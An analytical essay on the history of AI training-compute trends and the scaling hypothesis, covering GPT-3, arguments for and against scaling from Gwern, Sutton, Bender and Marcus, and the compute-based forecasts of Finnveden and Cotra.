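When a paper described its network in enough detail, OpenAI counted the operations directly. Otherwise it multiplied the number of GPUs by the training time and their speed, which it usually assumed was a third of the maximum. For AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, the two methods gave 0.0054 and 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. Amodei and Hernandez aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three, which is accurate enough for a trend that covers more than five powers of ten.

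Later studies with more systems found slower growth. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covered 123 milestone systems. Training compute doubled about every 20 months before the rise of deep learning around 2010, and about every six months afterwards. The paper also tentatively identified a separate group of very large models, mostly from big companies, that appeared from around 2015. Their compute started at a much higher level and grew more slowly.

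| Measurement | Systems | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Selected large training runs | 2012–2017 | about 11-fold | 3.4 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Milestone systems | about 2010–2022 | about 4-fold | about 6 |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | Very large models | about 2015–2022 | about 2.3-fold | about 10 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Ten largest at any time | 2010–2024 | 5.3-fold | 5.0 |
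| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable language models | 2017–2024 | 9.5-fold | 3.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5-fold | 5.2 |

Much of the disagreement comes from a few systems at the ends of the trend. OpenAI's series ended with AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program of 2017. A 300,000-fold increase over AlexNet implies about 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's current list gives AlphaGo Zero 6.5 × 10²⁰, less than 1 percent of that. Most of the program's compute went into playing games to generate training data, and the lower figure probably leaves that out. Using the lower figure lengthens the doubling time from AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero from 3.3 months to 5.8.

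In a 2024 analysis, Epoch AI estimated that after 2018, compute for the largest models grew 4.2-fold a year. This preferred estimate excludes two versions of AlphaGo because they distorted the trend. Including them lowers the growth rate to 3.3-fold a year.

The measured growth rate also depends on the period chosen. In Epoch AI's list, compute doubled every 3.5 months between AlexNet and Google's neural translation system of 2016, but only every 8 months between that system and GPT-3. Extrapolating the earlier rate to 2020 would have predicted far larger models than anyone had built by then.

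Language models grew faster than AI systems in general because they started from a low level. GPT-1 used less than 1 percent of the compute of Google's translation system from two years earlier. According to Epoch AI, growth among the largest language models slowed to about fivefold a year around mid-2020, once they had caught up with the largest AI systems of any kind. The date is uncertain by a year or more either way, but the catch-up explanation fits the figures. The pace from GPT-1 to GPT-3 was therefore a poor guide to later growth.

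Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November, still finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or roughly 10,000-fold in total. Better chips explain only part of the long-run increase. Epoch AI estimates that, each year, chips became 1.4 times as fast, developers used 1.7 times as many of them, and training runs lasted 1.5 times as long. These factors multiply to 3.6, somewhat below the 4.2-fold annual growth in the same analysis, because the data for each factor cover different models.

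### Whether GPT-3 was ahead of the trend

GPT-3 was a fairly modest step up in compute. In the previous seven months, AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that plays the video game StarCraft II, and Meena, a Google chatbot, had each used about 1.1 × 10²³ operations. GPT-3 used less than three times as many.

The step was much larger when measured in parameters. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as Turing-NLG, which Microsoft had announced three and a half months earlier. The size of the largest dense transformer had been doubling about every 2.8 months since GPT-1. At that rate a tenfold increase would have taken more than nine months, so GPT-3 came about half a year ahead of the trend.

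The third measure is perplexity. In a 2021 online debate about AI forecasting, one participant plotted perplexity results on the Penn Treebank test by date and estimated that ordinary progress would have reached GPT-3's level one or two years later. The participant considered GPT-3 a discontinuity, but not a very shocking one.

Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who had argued for the power of scaling, replied that GPT-3 mattered because the trend had continued when many researchers expected it to stop, and because new abilities had come with it. Hardly anyone, Gwern added, cared about GPT-3 for its perplexity on Penn Treebank. Gwern also argued that a trend line does not cause progress, because each method eventually levels off and the line continues only if someone finds another that works. No one could tell from the line when few-shot learning would appear or which ability would come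 next.

Some researchers had expected the gains from scaling to run out. The 2020 paper that Brown and colleagues disputed noted that doubling model size had added only 1.5 percentage points on LAMBADA. GPT-3 then broke the record on that test by a wide margin.

The forecaster answered that the claim was about predictability, not how interesting GPT-3 was, and found it suspicious that the supposed jumps occurred in things that were hard to measure. The Meena paper had found a nearly linear relation between a chatbot's perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged its replies to be. GPT-3's results support both sides, since trivia scores rose smoothly with model size while accuracy at three-digit addition jumped.

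Another participant compared perplexity with the number of transistors on a chip. Nobody could have used Moore's law to predict the iPhone, but the trend gave engineers good reason to expect more surprises from computing.

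## The scaling hypothesis: what it claims, and the arguments for and against

The dispute over GPT-3 was less about whether larger transformers predict text better than about what follows if they do. People use the name "scaling hypothesis" for at least three claims:

- Larger models, trained with more data and compute, predict text better.
- Larger models will keep gaining useful abilities.
- Scale alone is enough for general intelligence, meaning the ability to do most intellectual tasks about as well as people do.

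Evidence for the claim about prediction does not establish the claims about abilities or general intelligence. A power law for loss describes an average over tokens, and it does not show whether a model will be able to add. Models could also gain useful abilities for years and then level off well short of general intelligence. Kaplan and colleagues measured only prediction, while Brown and colleagues also measured abilities. Brown and colleagues expected scaling of pure text prediction to reach limits, so their GPT-3 paper does not endorse the claim about general intelligence.

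In 2020, Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* distinguished a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one. In the strong version, once researchers have an architecture that scales, they can train ever larger networks, and more sophisticated behaviour will emerge because it is the easiest way for a network to do well on large amounts of varied data. In the weak version, researchers must still invent the right algorithms piece by piece, for components roughly like the parts of a mammal's brain, and can then enlarge each one. Gwern, writing from outside the company, attributed this view to DeepMind. Both versions require enormous amounts of compute.

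### An argument with four premises

The claim that scale is enough for general intelligence needs all of the following:

1. Loss keeps falling as models, data and compute grow.
2. Lower loss brings broad ability.
3. Developers can obtain the compute and data they need.
4. No essential new idea is required.

The sceptical blog post *larger language models may disappoint you* reconstructs the enthusiasts' case in a similar way, starting with the expectation that more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. Its author denied that lower loss brings broad ability, and expected larger models to get better at producing text that sounds like abstract reasoning without becoming smart in any way that GPT-3 was not.

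The record up to 2020 supported each premise to a different degree.

| Premise | Support by 2020 | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Loss keeps falling | GPT-3 extended the earlier power law by a factor of 100 in compute | Kaplan and colleagues expected their laws to fail by about three times GPT-3's compute |
| Lower loss brings broad ability | GPT-3 did many tasks from a few examples in a prompt | On some tasks GPT-3 did no better than guessing |
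| Compute and data can be had | Compute had grown about 17,000-fold between GPT-1 and GPT-3, and GPT-3 used less than half of its filtered web text | Each further equal reduction in loss costs many times more than the last |
| No essential new idea is required | GPT-3 has nearly the same design as GPT-2 | That design was itself new in 2017, and LSTMs had fallen behind it |

The argument also requires that developers be able to afford enough compute to lower the loss to the level needed for general intelligence. By the compute law of 2020, halving the loss takes about a million times as much compute, while developers could plausibly afford a tenfold increase. Nobody knew how low the loss had to go. Gwern asked whether anyone could say what abilities a given reduction in loss would bring, and answered "Not that I know of".

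### Sutton's lesson from seventy years of research

In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), Rich Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, argued that general methods that take advantage of computation are the most effective in the end, by a large margin. He reasoned that the cost of computation keeps falling exponentially, but researchers plan as if their computers will stay the same. On a fixed computer, the obvious way to improve a program is to build in human knowledge.

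Sutton describes researchers repeatedly building their own understanding of a subject into programs. This helps at first and satisfies them, but progress then levels off, and a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that uses far more computation for search or learning. In chess, the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. About 20 years later, search and learning from self-play succeeded in Go. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words, sounds and the vocal tract. Computer vision moved from hand-designed features to neural networks.

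Language models fit the pattern fairly well. Google's 2005 translation system had no grammatical parser, yet it beat commercial products built on handwritten rules. But Sutton's essay does not mention language models, and his conclusion is narrower than the premise that no essential new idea is required. He thinks researchers should stop building in the contents of minds and build in only general methods for discovering them, and those methods still have to be found. He also chose only successes, so we can't tell from his essay how often a method received more computation and failed anyway.

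Six days later the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2019), in *A Better Lesson*, objected that human ingenuity was still needed but had moved to other parts of the work. People had designed convolutional networks, the standard networks for images, to recognise an object wherever it appeared in a picture. Brooks also pointed to the cost of huge datasets, the energy used in training and the slowing of Moore's law, which affect whether developers can get enough compute and data. Sutton had already allowed for convolution and some built-in invariances, so on design the two disagree mostly about how much structure to build in. The transformer is closer to Sutton's ideal, since even word order has to be supplied as an extra signal, but choosing attention over recurrence was an important human design decision.

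Sutton himself did not advocate scaling language models. In *Dario Amodei*, a 2026 interview, Dwarkesh Patel described him as unpersuaded by them and tentatively paraphrased his objection, which was that a system with the core of human learning would not need billions of dollars' worth of data and specially built practice environments to learn to use a spreadsheet. Amodei, by then chief executive of Anthropic, agreed that models need far more text than people do and called this a puzzle, but guessed that it might not matter. He suggested that training does part of what evolution did for humans, since a network, unlike a brain, starts from random numbers.

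### Why prediction might require understanding

Gwern's essay contains the fullest argument that lowering a language model's loss gives it broad abilities. People produce text that depends on logic, causes, physical objects and other people's motives. A model that predicts such text well has to capture whatever the text depends on, and it learns the easy parts first.

Gwern traces the process in bits per character. A program with no knowledge of text needs 8 bits for each character. Learning the frequencies of letters and spaces brings this down to about 5, and learning which words exist brings it to 3 or 4. Learning associations between words, such as nautical terms in sea stories, brings it below 3. At around 2 bits, sentences begin to make sense, and between 1 and 2, a few sentences in a row can pass for human writing. Gwern puts human performance near 0.7, within the range Shannon estimated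 in 1951.

The later improvements lower the average loss only slightly but make a large difference to meaning. In the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream", a model that guesses at random between "he" and "she" adds one bit to its loss. Averaged over the sentence's 73 characters, that is about 0.014 bits per character, yet any reader would notice the mistake. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences ago raises the average even less. On this view, the last few tenths of a bit of improvement contain most of what we call reasoning.

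Gwern argues that size matters because networks learn shortcuts first. A network can easily memorise a small set of additions, but there are 810,000 ordered pairs of three-digit numbers, and at some point a procedure for adding takes up less of the network than a table of answers. Training a large model on enough varied text would therefore push it from memorising towards general methods. GPT-3's errors in carrying fit this explanation, but they do not show what the network was computing.

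If a model predicted text as well as a person in every situation, it would be hard to deny that it understood. Gwern called this argument "logically impeccable" but admitted never having found it convincing. It does not show that any real model will predict that well. A model might need more text than exists, have to be absurdly large, require a different architecture, or go on absorbing facts without learning to reason. GPT-3 changed Gwern's mind, because Gwern had expected the scaling curves to bend before 100 billion parameters and they had not.

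Gwern's essay overstates this evidence in one place. Gwern put GPT-2's loss at about 3.3 and GPT-3's at 1.73, and concluded that GPT-3 had roughly halved the loss. The 3.3 is the base-2 logarithm of a perplexity of 10, so it is in bits, while the 1.73 comes from a formula that uses natural logarithms. In natural logarithms, GPT-2's loss is 2.30, so the reduction is about 25 percent. The two losses are also for different text. Prediction therefore improved less than Gwern thought, which also means that GPT-3's new abilities required a smaller improvement. For a model with 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, Gwern projected a loss of 1.24, a further reduction of 28 percent, which is slightly more than the corrected reduction from GPT-2 to GPT-3.

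The Janelle example can also support the sceptical case. If a vital distinction is worth only a hundredth of a bit, training gives a model little reward for learning it. *Experience Grounds Language* (Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues, 2020) argued that the usual training loss discourages models from learning rare events properly, because common ones dominate it. Amodei said in 2023 that he did not expect scaling to stall, but that if it did, and a change of architecture did not help, this would be his explanation.

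Gwern was confident that larger models could be afforded. Training GPT-3 had cost perhaps $5 million, and models with trillions of parameters might cost $10 million to $100 million, which is a lot for a machine learning project but little for a government or a large scientific programme.

### What Sutskever and Amodei believed before GPT-3

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave his view of scaling in early 2020, before GPT-3 came out, in an interview with Lex Fridman (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said of neural networks that "you make them larger and they keep getting better", and that every year researchers decided deep learning had gone as far as it could, only for it to go further. He thought the networks that eventually reason might look very similar to existing ones, "maybe a little bit more recurrent, maybe a little bit deeper". This comes close to saying that no essential new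 idea is required, but he also expected many breakthroughs that would not need much compute.

In the same interview he recalled how he came to this view around 2010. Neurons fire slowly, perhaps ten times in a tenth of a second, and a person can recognise an object in that time. A ten-layer network should therefore be able to do it too, if someone could train a large enough one on enough data. By his account the ideas already existed, but the field lacked data, compute and the conviction that combining them would work. He did not think the doubters had been foolish, because at the time other methods worked better than neural networks for almost everything.

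Amodei's account is entirely recollection. Speaking to Patel in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, he said his view formed gradually between 2014 and 2017. It began at Baidu, where he found that a recurrent network for speech recognition improved in the same regular way whether he added layers, trained it for longer or gave it more data. At first he assumed this was peculiar to speech. Then he met Sutskever, who told him that "The models, they just want to learn", and he later saw similar patterns in video games and robotics. GPT-1 convinced him about language, because a model trained to predict text needed only a little further training to do different tasks.

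He also described an internal document called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". From memory, it listed seven things that matter:

- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of data
- the length of training
- an objective that can keep scaling
- two conditions for keeping the calculations numerically stable

The document argued that clever new methods matter little beyond these. Amodei dates it to 2017 but also says that GPT-1 had just come out. GPT-1 came out in June 2018, so one of the two details must be wrong.

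He has also given different accounts of when he was convinced, and of what. In 2026 he told Patel that in 2019 he had given the idea about a 50 percent chance. At the Council on Foreign Relations, he said that a group at OpenAI that later founded Anthropic recognized the scaling hypothesis in 2019 and 2020. He may mean a general pattern when he gives the earlier dates and the scaling of language models when he gives the later ones. In 2020 he was still not certain that larger text predictors were the best way forward. After seeing GPT-3, he wondered whether adding reinforcement learning would be more efficient than further scaling.

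The seven-item list makes the premise about new ideas easier to defend but harder to test. The list includes reinforcement learning as another objective that can scale, so a success that depends on it still supports the hypothesis. The same problem arises with architecture. Amodei thinks LSTMs would have improved at a different rate from transformers because they cannot attend to distant text. Gwern thought recurrent networks would probably have worked too, at greater expense. If researchers can describe every invention afterwards as removing an obstacle to scale, no evidence could show that a new idea was essential. To test the premise, they would have to specify beforehand which changes count as new ideas.

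### "Not the path forward"

In a paper published in April 2020, a month before GPT-3, Bisk and colleagues described five "world scopes" from which a system might learn language: a single collection of text, the internet, perception, physical action and social life. They wrote that most research was at the internet stage.

"Experience Grounds Language" asks whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. From a small corpus, a system might learn only that all three can be held. Internet text would add that oranges and baseballs roll. Pictures and video would help show how easily each one deforms, though the baseballs in them are mostly being hit hard. Only a system that handles the objects would learn that an orange has a weight and texture like a baseball's but a peel that gives way like a banana's.

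They did not deny that large models had produced impressive results. Their evidence for diminishing returns came from LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict a passage's last word. Models with 1.5, 8.3 and 17 billion parameters all scored below 68 percent and within a few points of each other. They concluded that expanding hardware and data "by orders of magnitude is not the path forward", and that models would need other kinds of training, such as perception. This conclusion challenges the premises that lower loss brings broad ability and that no essential new idea is required.

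Brown and colleagues quoted the phrase and answered that the path was "still promising", since GPT-3 had raised the record by eight points without any examples in the prompt. Their own results make this reply less decisive. The 13-billion-parameter version of GPT-3, though smaller than the previous record holder, already scored 72.5 percent, so more than half of the eight points came from something other than size. Going from 13 billion to 175 billion parameters added 3.7 points, or about one point per doubling, compared with about 1.4 points per doubling between 1.5 billion and 17 billion.

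The few-shot results are a better reply. When the prompt included examples to show the format, a version of GPT-3 with only 2.7 billion parameters beat the old record, so size was not the only thing that had kept earlier scores low. Bisk and colleagues were right that each doubling brought only a small gain on the test as researchers then ran it, but wrong to treat this as a limit on the models.

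The two papers were closer on the need for other kinds of experience. Brown and colleagues cited Bisk's paper when they listed GPT-3's lack of grounding in video or physical interaction as a limitation. GPT-3 had still learned a surprising amount about the physical world from text. It scored 82.8 percent on PIQA, the everyday physics test that Bisk had helped create, while the best fine-tuned system scored 79.4 percent. Overlap between the test and GPT-3's training text may explain some of that lead.

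### Form, meaning and the octopus

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) argues that a system trained only on linguistic form "has a priori no way to learn meaning", an objection that does not depend on any trend. Form is the visible part of language, such as marks on a page. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between form and what a speaker intends to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system trained only on form therefore has just one side of the relation. The essay *To Dissect an Octopus* traces the debate to a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018, and notes that the paper won an award at its conference.

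The octopus is from the paper's main thought experiment. Two people on separate desert islands exchange messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the patterns in their messages, and eventually cuts the line and impersonates one of them. It can manage small talk, but when a bear attacks the other person, who asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has no useful answer, because it has never connected words such as "bear" and "stick" with the things they refer to.

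If meaning is by definition a link to something outside text, then text-only models of any size cannot learn it. But the scaling argument is about ability, and the definition does not show that such models lack ability. The bear example is meant to show this, but the octopus has heard only two people talking. Web text contains many descriptions of bears, sticks and weapons, so a model trained on it could suggest something sensible whether or not one says that it understands. Gwern similarly replies that text carries many traces of the world that produced it.

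Bender and Koller also made one testable prediction. In an appendix, they asked GPT-2 to complete "Three plus five equals", found that it could not, and argued that no pure language model could solve the problem. GPT-3 answered every two-digit addition problem in its test correctly. They could still say that GPT-3 does not know what numbers are, but a limit of that kind does not obviously restrict what a model can do.

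### "Stochastic parrots" and the question of cost

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) asked whether language models could be too big. They called a language model a "stochastic parrot" because, they argued, it joins sequences of words according to how likely they are to occur together, without reference to meaning. They recommended weighing environmental impact and financial cost first, choosing and documenting training data carefully instead of taking in everything on the web, and encouraging research beyond ever larger models.

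"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" traces the field from n-gram models through word vectors and ELMo to transformers, and this history supports part of the case for scale. It notes that translation scores rose steadily as Google's n-gram models received more text, and that transformers have kept benefiting from more parameters and data. The paper mistakenly gives Google's 2007 model 1.8 trillion n-grams, which is about the number of tokens it was trained on. It also says that extra parameters brought LSTMs no noticeable gain, which is hard to reconcile with how much the LSTMs of 2016 improved as their recurrent layers grew.

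The paper's argument about meaning, which repeats Bender and Koller's, concerns the premise that lower loss brings broad ability. Its argument about cost concerns whether developers should obtain the compute and data, and only indirectly whether they can. Someone could accept all of its warnings about energy use and biased text and still expect larger models to be more capable. The language researcher Yoav Goldberg replied in January 2021 that most of the dangers the paper lists do not depend on size, so smaller models would share them.

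### Marcus on what the loss does not measure

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, which disputes three of the four premises. He wrote that scaling laws are observations that might stop holding, as Moore's law did, rather than laws of nature like gravity. More importantly, they describe how well a model predicts words, and Marcus argued that this is not comprehension. He cited Google's finding that enlarging its chatbot made it more fluent but not much more trustworthy. He also thought an essential idea was missing, the explicit rules and variables used in algebra and computer code. He proposed systems that combine these with neural networks. His examples included a 2021 contest in the computer game NetHack, in which a program built on explicit rules easily beat the best neural network.

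Two months later, Gwern concluded the opposite in *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, writing that the hypothesis "holds up". The blogger Scott Alexander answered Marcus more directly in June. Marcus had published lists of questions that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-3 had then answered many of them correctly. Alexander expected larger models to overcome GPT-3's failures in the same way. Marcus replied that new errors of the same kind were still easy to find, and that correct answers to published questions did not prove understanding.

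An exchange like this can continue indefinitely unless someone names a test in advance. In 2020, Gwern asked sceptics what specific task or number would change their minds. Marcus gave an answer in May 2022, when he offered Elon Musk a $100,000 bet that AI would manage fewer than three of five tasks by 2029. The tasks were to follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description, and turn arbitrary published mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check.

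## How the trend changed forecasts, budgets and research

By the end of 2020, two forecasters had used the scaling trend to make explicit predictions, one about test scores and one about dates. Technology companies were also spending much more on training, although Microsoft made its largest early commitment before GPT-3 or the 2020 scaling laws existed.

### From test scores to the price of a training run

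Scaling laws predict loss, but most people care more about what a model can do. In December 2020, Lukas Finnveden, in *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, estimated how much compute a model like GPT-3 would need to get close to the best possible scores on the tests in the GPT-3 paper. The calculation had five steps:

1. Finnveden took the few-shot scores of all eight GPT-3 models, sorted the tests into 11 categories, and rescaled the scores so that guessing counted as 0 and the estimated maximum as 1. On a four-choice test with a maximum of 100 percent, for example, a score of 55 percent becomes (55 − 25)/(100 − 25), or 0.4.
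2. He plotted these scores against each model's loss instead of its size. All eight models had trained on 300 billion tokens, which by the rules of 2020 was inefficiently much for the small ones. A plot against size would therefore have understated the gain from a larger, well-planned model.
3. He fitted both straight lines and S-shaped curves, which flatten as scores approach the maximum. He preferred the S-curves as a best guess, but thought they were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.
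4. With a formula from Kaplan and colleagues, he found the cheapest combination of parameters and text for each level of loss. Along this path, the text grows as N^0.74, so the training compute, 6ND, grows as N^1.74.
5. He converted compute into money at 2.4 × 10¹⁷ operations per dollar.

Finnveden concluded that near-maximum scores would require at least 1,000 times GPT-3's compute, which would cost about $1 billion at 2020 prices. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to 1 million times GPT-3's compute would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better algorithms and cheaper chips might reduce that cost to between $1 billion and $10 billion within five to ten years. He expected that developers could easily adapt such a model to customer service and routine office work, but that it would probably not automate most of the economy.

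The forecast assumes that two models with the same loss will do about equally well on the tests, even if one is larger and the other was trained for longer. It also assumes steady progress, which was true of most categories, but scores on arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed near zero and then rose steeply. Finnveden suspected that these were narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick.

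Finnveden checked the forecast twice. *PaLM in "Extrapolating GPT-N performance"*, from April 2022, added Google's new 540-billion-parameter model to the chart. Its average score was on the predicted curve, with some categories above and others below. In May 2023 he added GPT-4, although OpenAI had reported its results on only four of the more than 20 tests. GPT-4's average was as predicted, but it did better than predicted on school science and worse on resolving pronouns and on numerical questions about a passage. Finnveden considered both results slightly disappointing, because two or three years of better algorithms should have put the new models above the curve. The checks were weak tests of the method, since models had nearly reached the maximum score on many of these benchmarks.

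Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023) found a similar pattern on harder tests. Overall scores followed a fairly smooth S-curve across 36 model sizes from 11 recent architectures, which spanned a 100,000-fold range in compute.

### From the human brain to a date

In September 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the foundation Open Philanthropy, shared *Draft report on AI timelines*, her attempt to forecast when AI would transform the world. She warned that many of the numbers could still change. She defined a "transformative model" as one that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, if people ran many copies of it.

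Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) explains the calculation. Cotra first estimated how much compute it would take to train such a model with 2020 methods, then when a developer could afford that much. Nobody had trained a transformative model, so she based the first estimate on several comparisons with biology, which she called biological anchors.

The three anchors with the most combined weight assume that the model would need about as much processing power as a human brain. Their estimates follow from a product of three quantities:

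training compute = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs to process as much data as a person handles in one second. H is the "effective horizon length", the number of such seconds of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. D is the number of data points needed for training, which Cotra calculated from the parameter count using scaling laws. H is small for predicting the next word, which gives feedback almost at once, but it could be much larger for managing a long project, which may give useful feedback only after weeks. If H is a thousand times as long, training takes a thousand times as much compute, and Cotra considered the value of H her largest source of uncertainty.

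| Anchor | What it assumes | Typical compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training takes about as much computation as a brain performs from birth to age 32 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | Brain-like processing power, as many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within about 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
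| Long horizon | Brain-like processing power, feedback within about 32 years | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training takes as much computation as all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10 percent to the possibility that all these figures were far too low. Training GPT-3 had taken about 3 × 10²³ operations, so even the lifetime anchor required more than 30,000 times as many.

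For the second half of the calculation, Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute needed every two to three years and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years. She also assumed that after 2025, spending on the largest training run would double every two years, up to 1 percent of the GDP of the world's largest economy. She then compared the compute a developer could afford each year with the range of estimates in the table. The result was a probability of about 8 percent that a transformative model would be affordable before 2030, 47 percent before 2050 and 78 percent before 2100. Cotra chose 2050 as her median.

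The Chinchilla result of 2022 made AI progress look faster by Finnveden's method and slower by Cotra's. It lowered the compute needed to reach a given loss, so Finnveden's method predicted high test scores sooner. Cotra's main anchors instead set the size of the model by comparison with the brain, and Chinchilla implied that a model of any given size should be trained on more text. When Finnveden put the new rule into a copy of Cotra's forecasting model, the median compute required under those anchors rose about 300-fold.

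### How the dates moved

In August 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040, mainly because she had lowered her bar for "transformative". She now thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could help automate everything else. She also gave more weight to short horizons, since a model might speed up AI research without first learning to master new skills as efficiently as people do. She later gave even odds of reaching a substantially weaker milestone by 2031 or 2032. In early 2026 she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that the software forecasts she had made in January for that year already seemed much too conservative.

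Scott Alexander, in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), attributes most of the original error to one input, the rate at which better algorithms make training more efficient. Cotra had assumed a gain of about 1.3 times a year, based mainly on a study of image classifiers, and acknowledged that she had spent less time on this input than on any other part of the model. Epoch AI later estimated 3 times a year. Together with smaller corrections, this meant that effective compute, which combines the operations available with how efficiently developers use them, had grown 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold.

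The medium-horizon anchor requires about 100 billion times GPT-3's compute. If compute grew at a steady 3.6-fold a year, developers would take about 20 years to reach that amount. At 10.7-fold a year, they would take less than 11. In 2025, the analyst John Crox put the revised growth rates into a successor to Cotra's model and got a date of 2030.

*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that estimating the required compute was the hard part, and that Cotra got it seriously wrong. Alexander replies in effect that the extreme anchors cancel out, since using only the anchor based on a human brain with a horizon of hours to days hardly changes the model's result. This shows that the forecast did not depend on the extreme anchors, but not that the brain is the right comparison. Forecasters can check the growth rates against data, but must wait until someone trains a transformative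 model to check the compute requirement.

### Microsoft's billion dollars

In March 2019 OpenAI, founded as a nonprofit, created a company that could take investors' money, saying it would need to spend billions of dollars on computing, staff and AI supercomputers. In July Microsoft invested $1 billion, about as much as OpenAI's founders and first donors had pledged in 2015, and agreed to build computing systems with OpenAI. The supercomputer that Microsoft announced in May 2020 had more than 285,000 processor cores and 10,000 GPUs. OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on hardware supplied by Microsoft.

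Microsoft invested in OpenAI before GPT-3 existed and six months before Kaplan and colleagues published their scaling laws. OpenAI's stated reason for the deal shows that it already expected progress to require far more compute. A June 2019 email from Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, documents the company's motive. The email became public in 2024 through the US antitrust case against Google. Scott was very worried that Microsoft was years behind Google in large-scale machine learning. Microsoft had taken about six months to train its own copy of the larger BERT, because its computing infrastructure was not good enough. Fear of a competitor therefore mattered at least as much as any particular forecast of what larger models would do.

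### Why dense models stopped growing at 540 billion parameters

Several larger dense models followed GPT-3. The table calculates compute as 6ND. Its figures for PaLM 2's size and amount of training text were leaked to CNBC.

| Model | Developer | Announced | Parameters (billions) | Training tokens (billions) | Tokens per parameter | Compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 | 300 | 1.7 | 3.1 × 10²³ |
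| Megatron-Turing NLG | Microsoft and NVIDIA | October 2021 | 530 | 270 | 0.5 | 8.6 × 10²³ |
| Gopher | DeepMind | December 2021 | 280 | 300 | 1.1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
| PaLM | Google | April 2022 | 540 | 780 | 1.4 | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| PaLM 2, largest | Google | May 2023 | 340 | 3,600 | 10.6 | 7.3 × 10²⁴ |

Megatron-Turing NLG had three times as many parameters as GPT-3 but trained on slightly less text. The allocation rule of 2020 had favored adding parameters over adding text. PaLM was barely larger than Megatron-Turing NLG, but Google trained it with nearly three times as much compute and text. According to Google's *Pathways Language Model (PaLM)* announcement, PaLM beat earlier large models on 28 of 29 English language tasks when given a few examples.

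Not every developer in these years was trying to build the largest model, although the parameter counts in the headlines fit the common description of the period as a race in size. Gopher came out two months after Megatron-Turing NLG with about half as many parameters.

The Chinchilla paper, which appeared days before PaLM, gave developers a strong reason to train smaller models on more text. Google changed course with PaLM 2. In a passage Simon Willison quotes in *PaLM 2*, the model's developers wrote that its largest version was significantly smaller than the largest PaLM but took more compute to train, and performed significantly better. They also credited careful data selection and efficient design for the improvement, and noted that a smaller model is cheaper to run.

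Running costs would have limited dense models even without Chinchilla. A developer pays for training once but pays for every word the model reads or writes, and the cost per word rises roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. In 2020, when one cent bought about 250 tokens from GPT-3, Finnveden calculated how large a model would have to be for a single word to cost a cent. At about 1.4 tokens per word, that is roughly 180 times GPT-3's size. He thought such a price could seriously limit a model's use for small, routine tasks. Mixture-of-experts designs avoided much of this cost.

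Compute budgets for frontier language models kept growing after the race to add parameters ended. According to leaked figures, PaLM 2 took almost three times as much compute as PaLM.

### What researchers expected

In October 2020 OpenAI and Stanford University held a workshop on GPT-3 for researchers from computer science, linguistics, philosophy and other fields. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues, 2021) reports that several participants were optimistic that the trends would continue in models much larger than GPT-3. One said that the growth in ability with scale "feels like a law of physics or thermodynamics". Others thought language models would always rely on accidental patterns in their data and never learn about causes. One participant countered that, with enough text, a model might learn about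 causes from natural experiments, as economists do.

The summary does not include how many people took part or how many held each view, and it omits their names under the meeting's rules. It shows that belief in continued scaling was respectable among people close to GPT-3, but not how common it was. Tamkin and colleagues listed the limits of scaling as an open question.

In a 2022 survey, Julian Michael and colleagues asked 480 people, mostly language researchers, whether scaled-up versions of existing techniques, with the compute and data that could exist this century, would be enough to solve practically any important real-world problem in language processing. Only 17 percent agreed, but respondents had guessed, on average, that 47 percent would. They may have overestimated their colleagues' faith in scale because its advocates were unusually visible.

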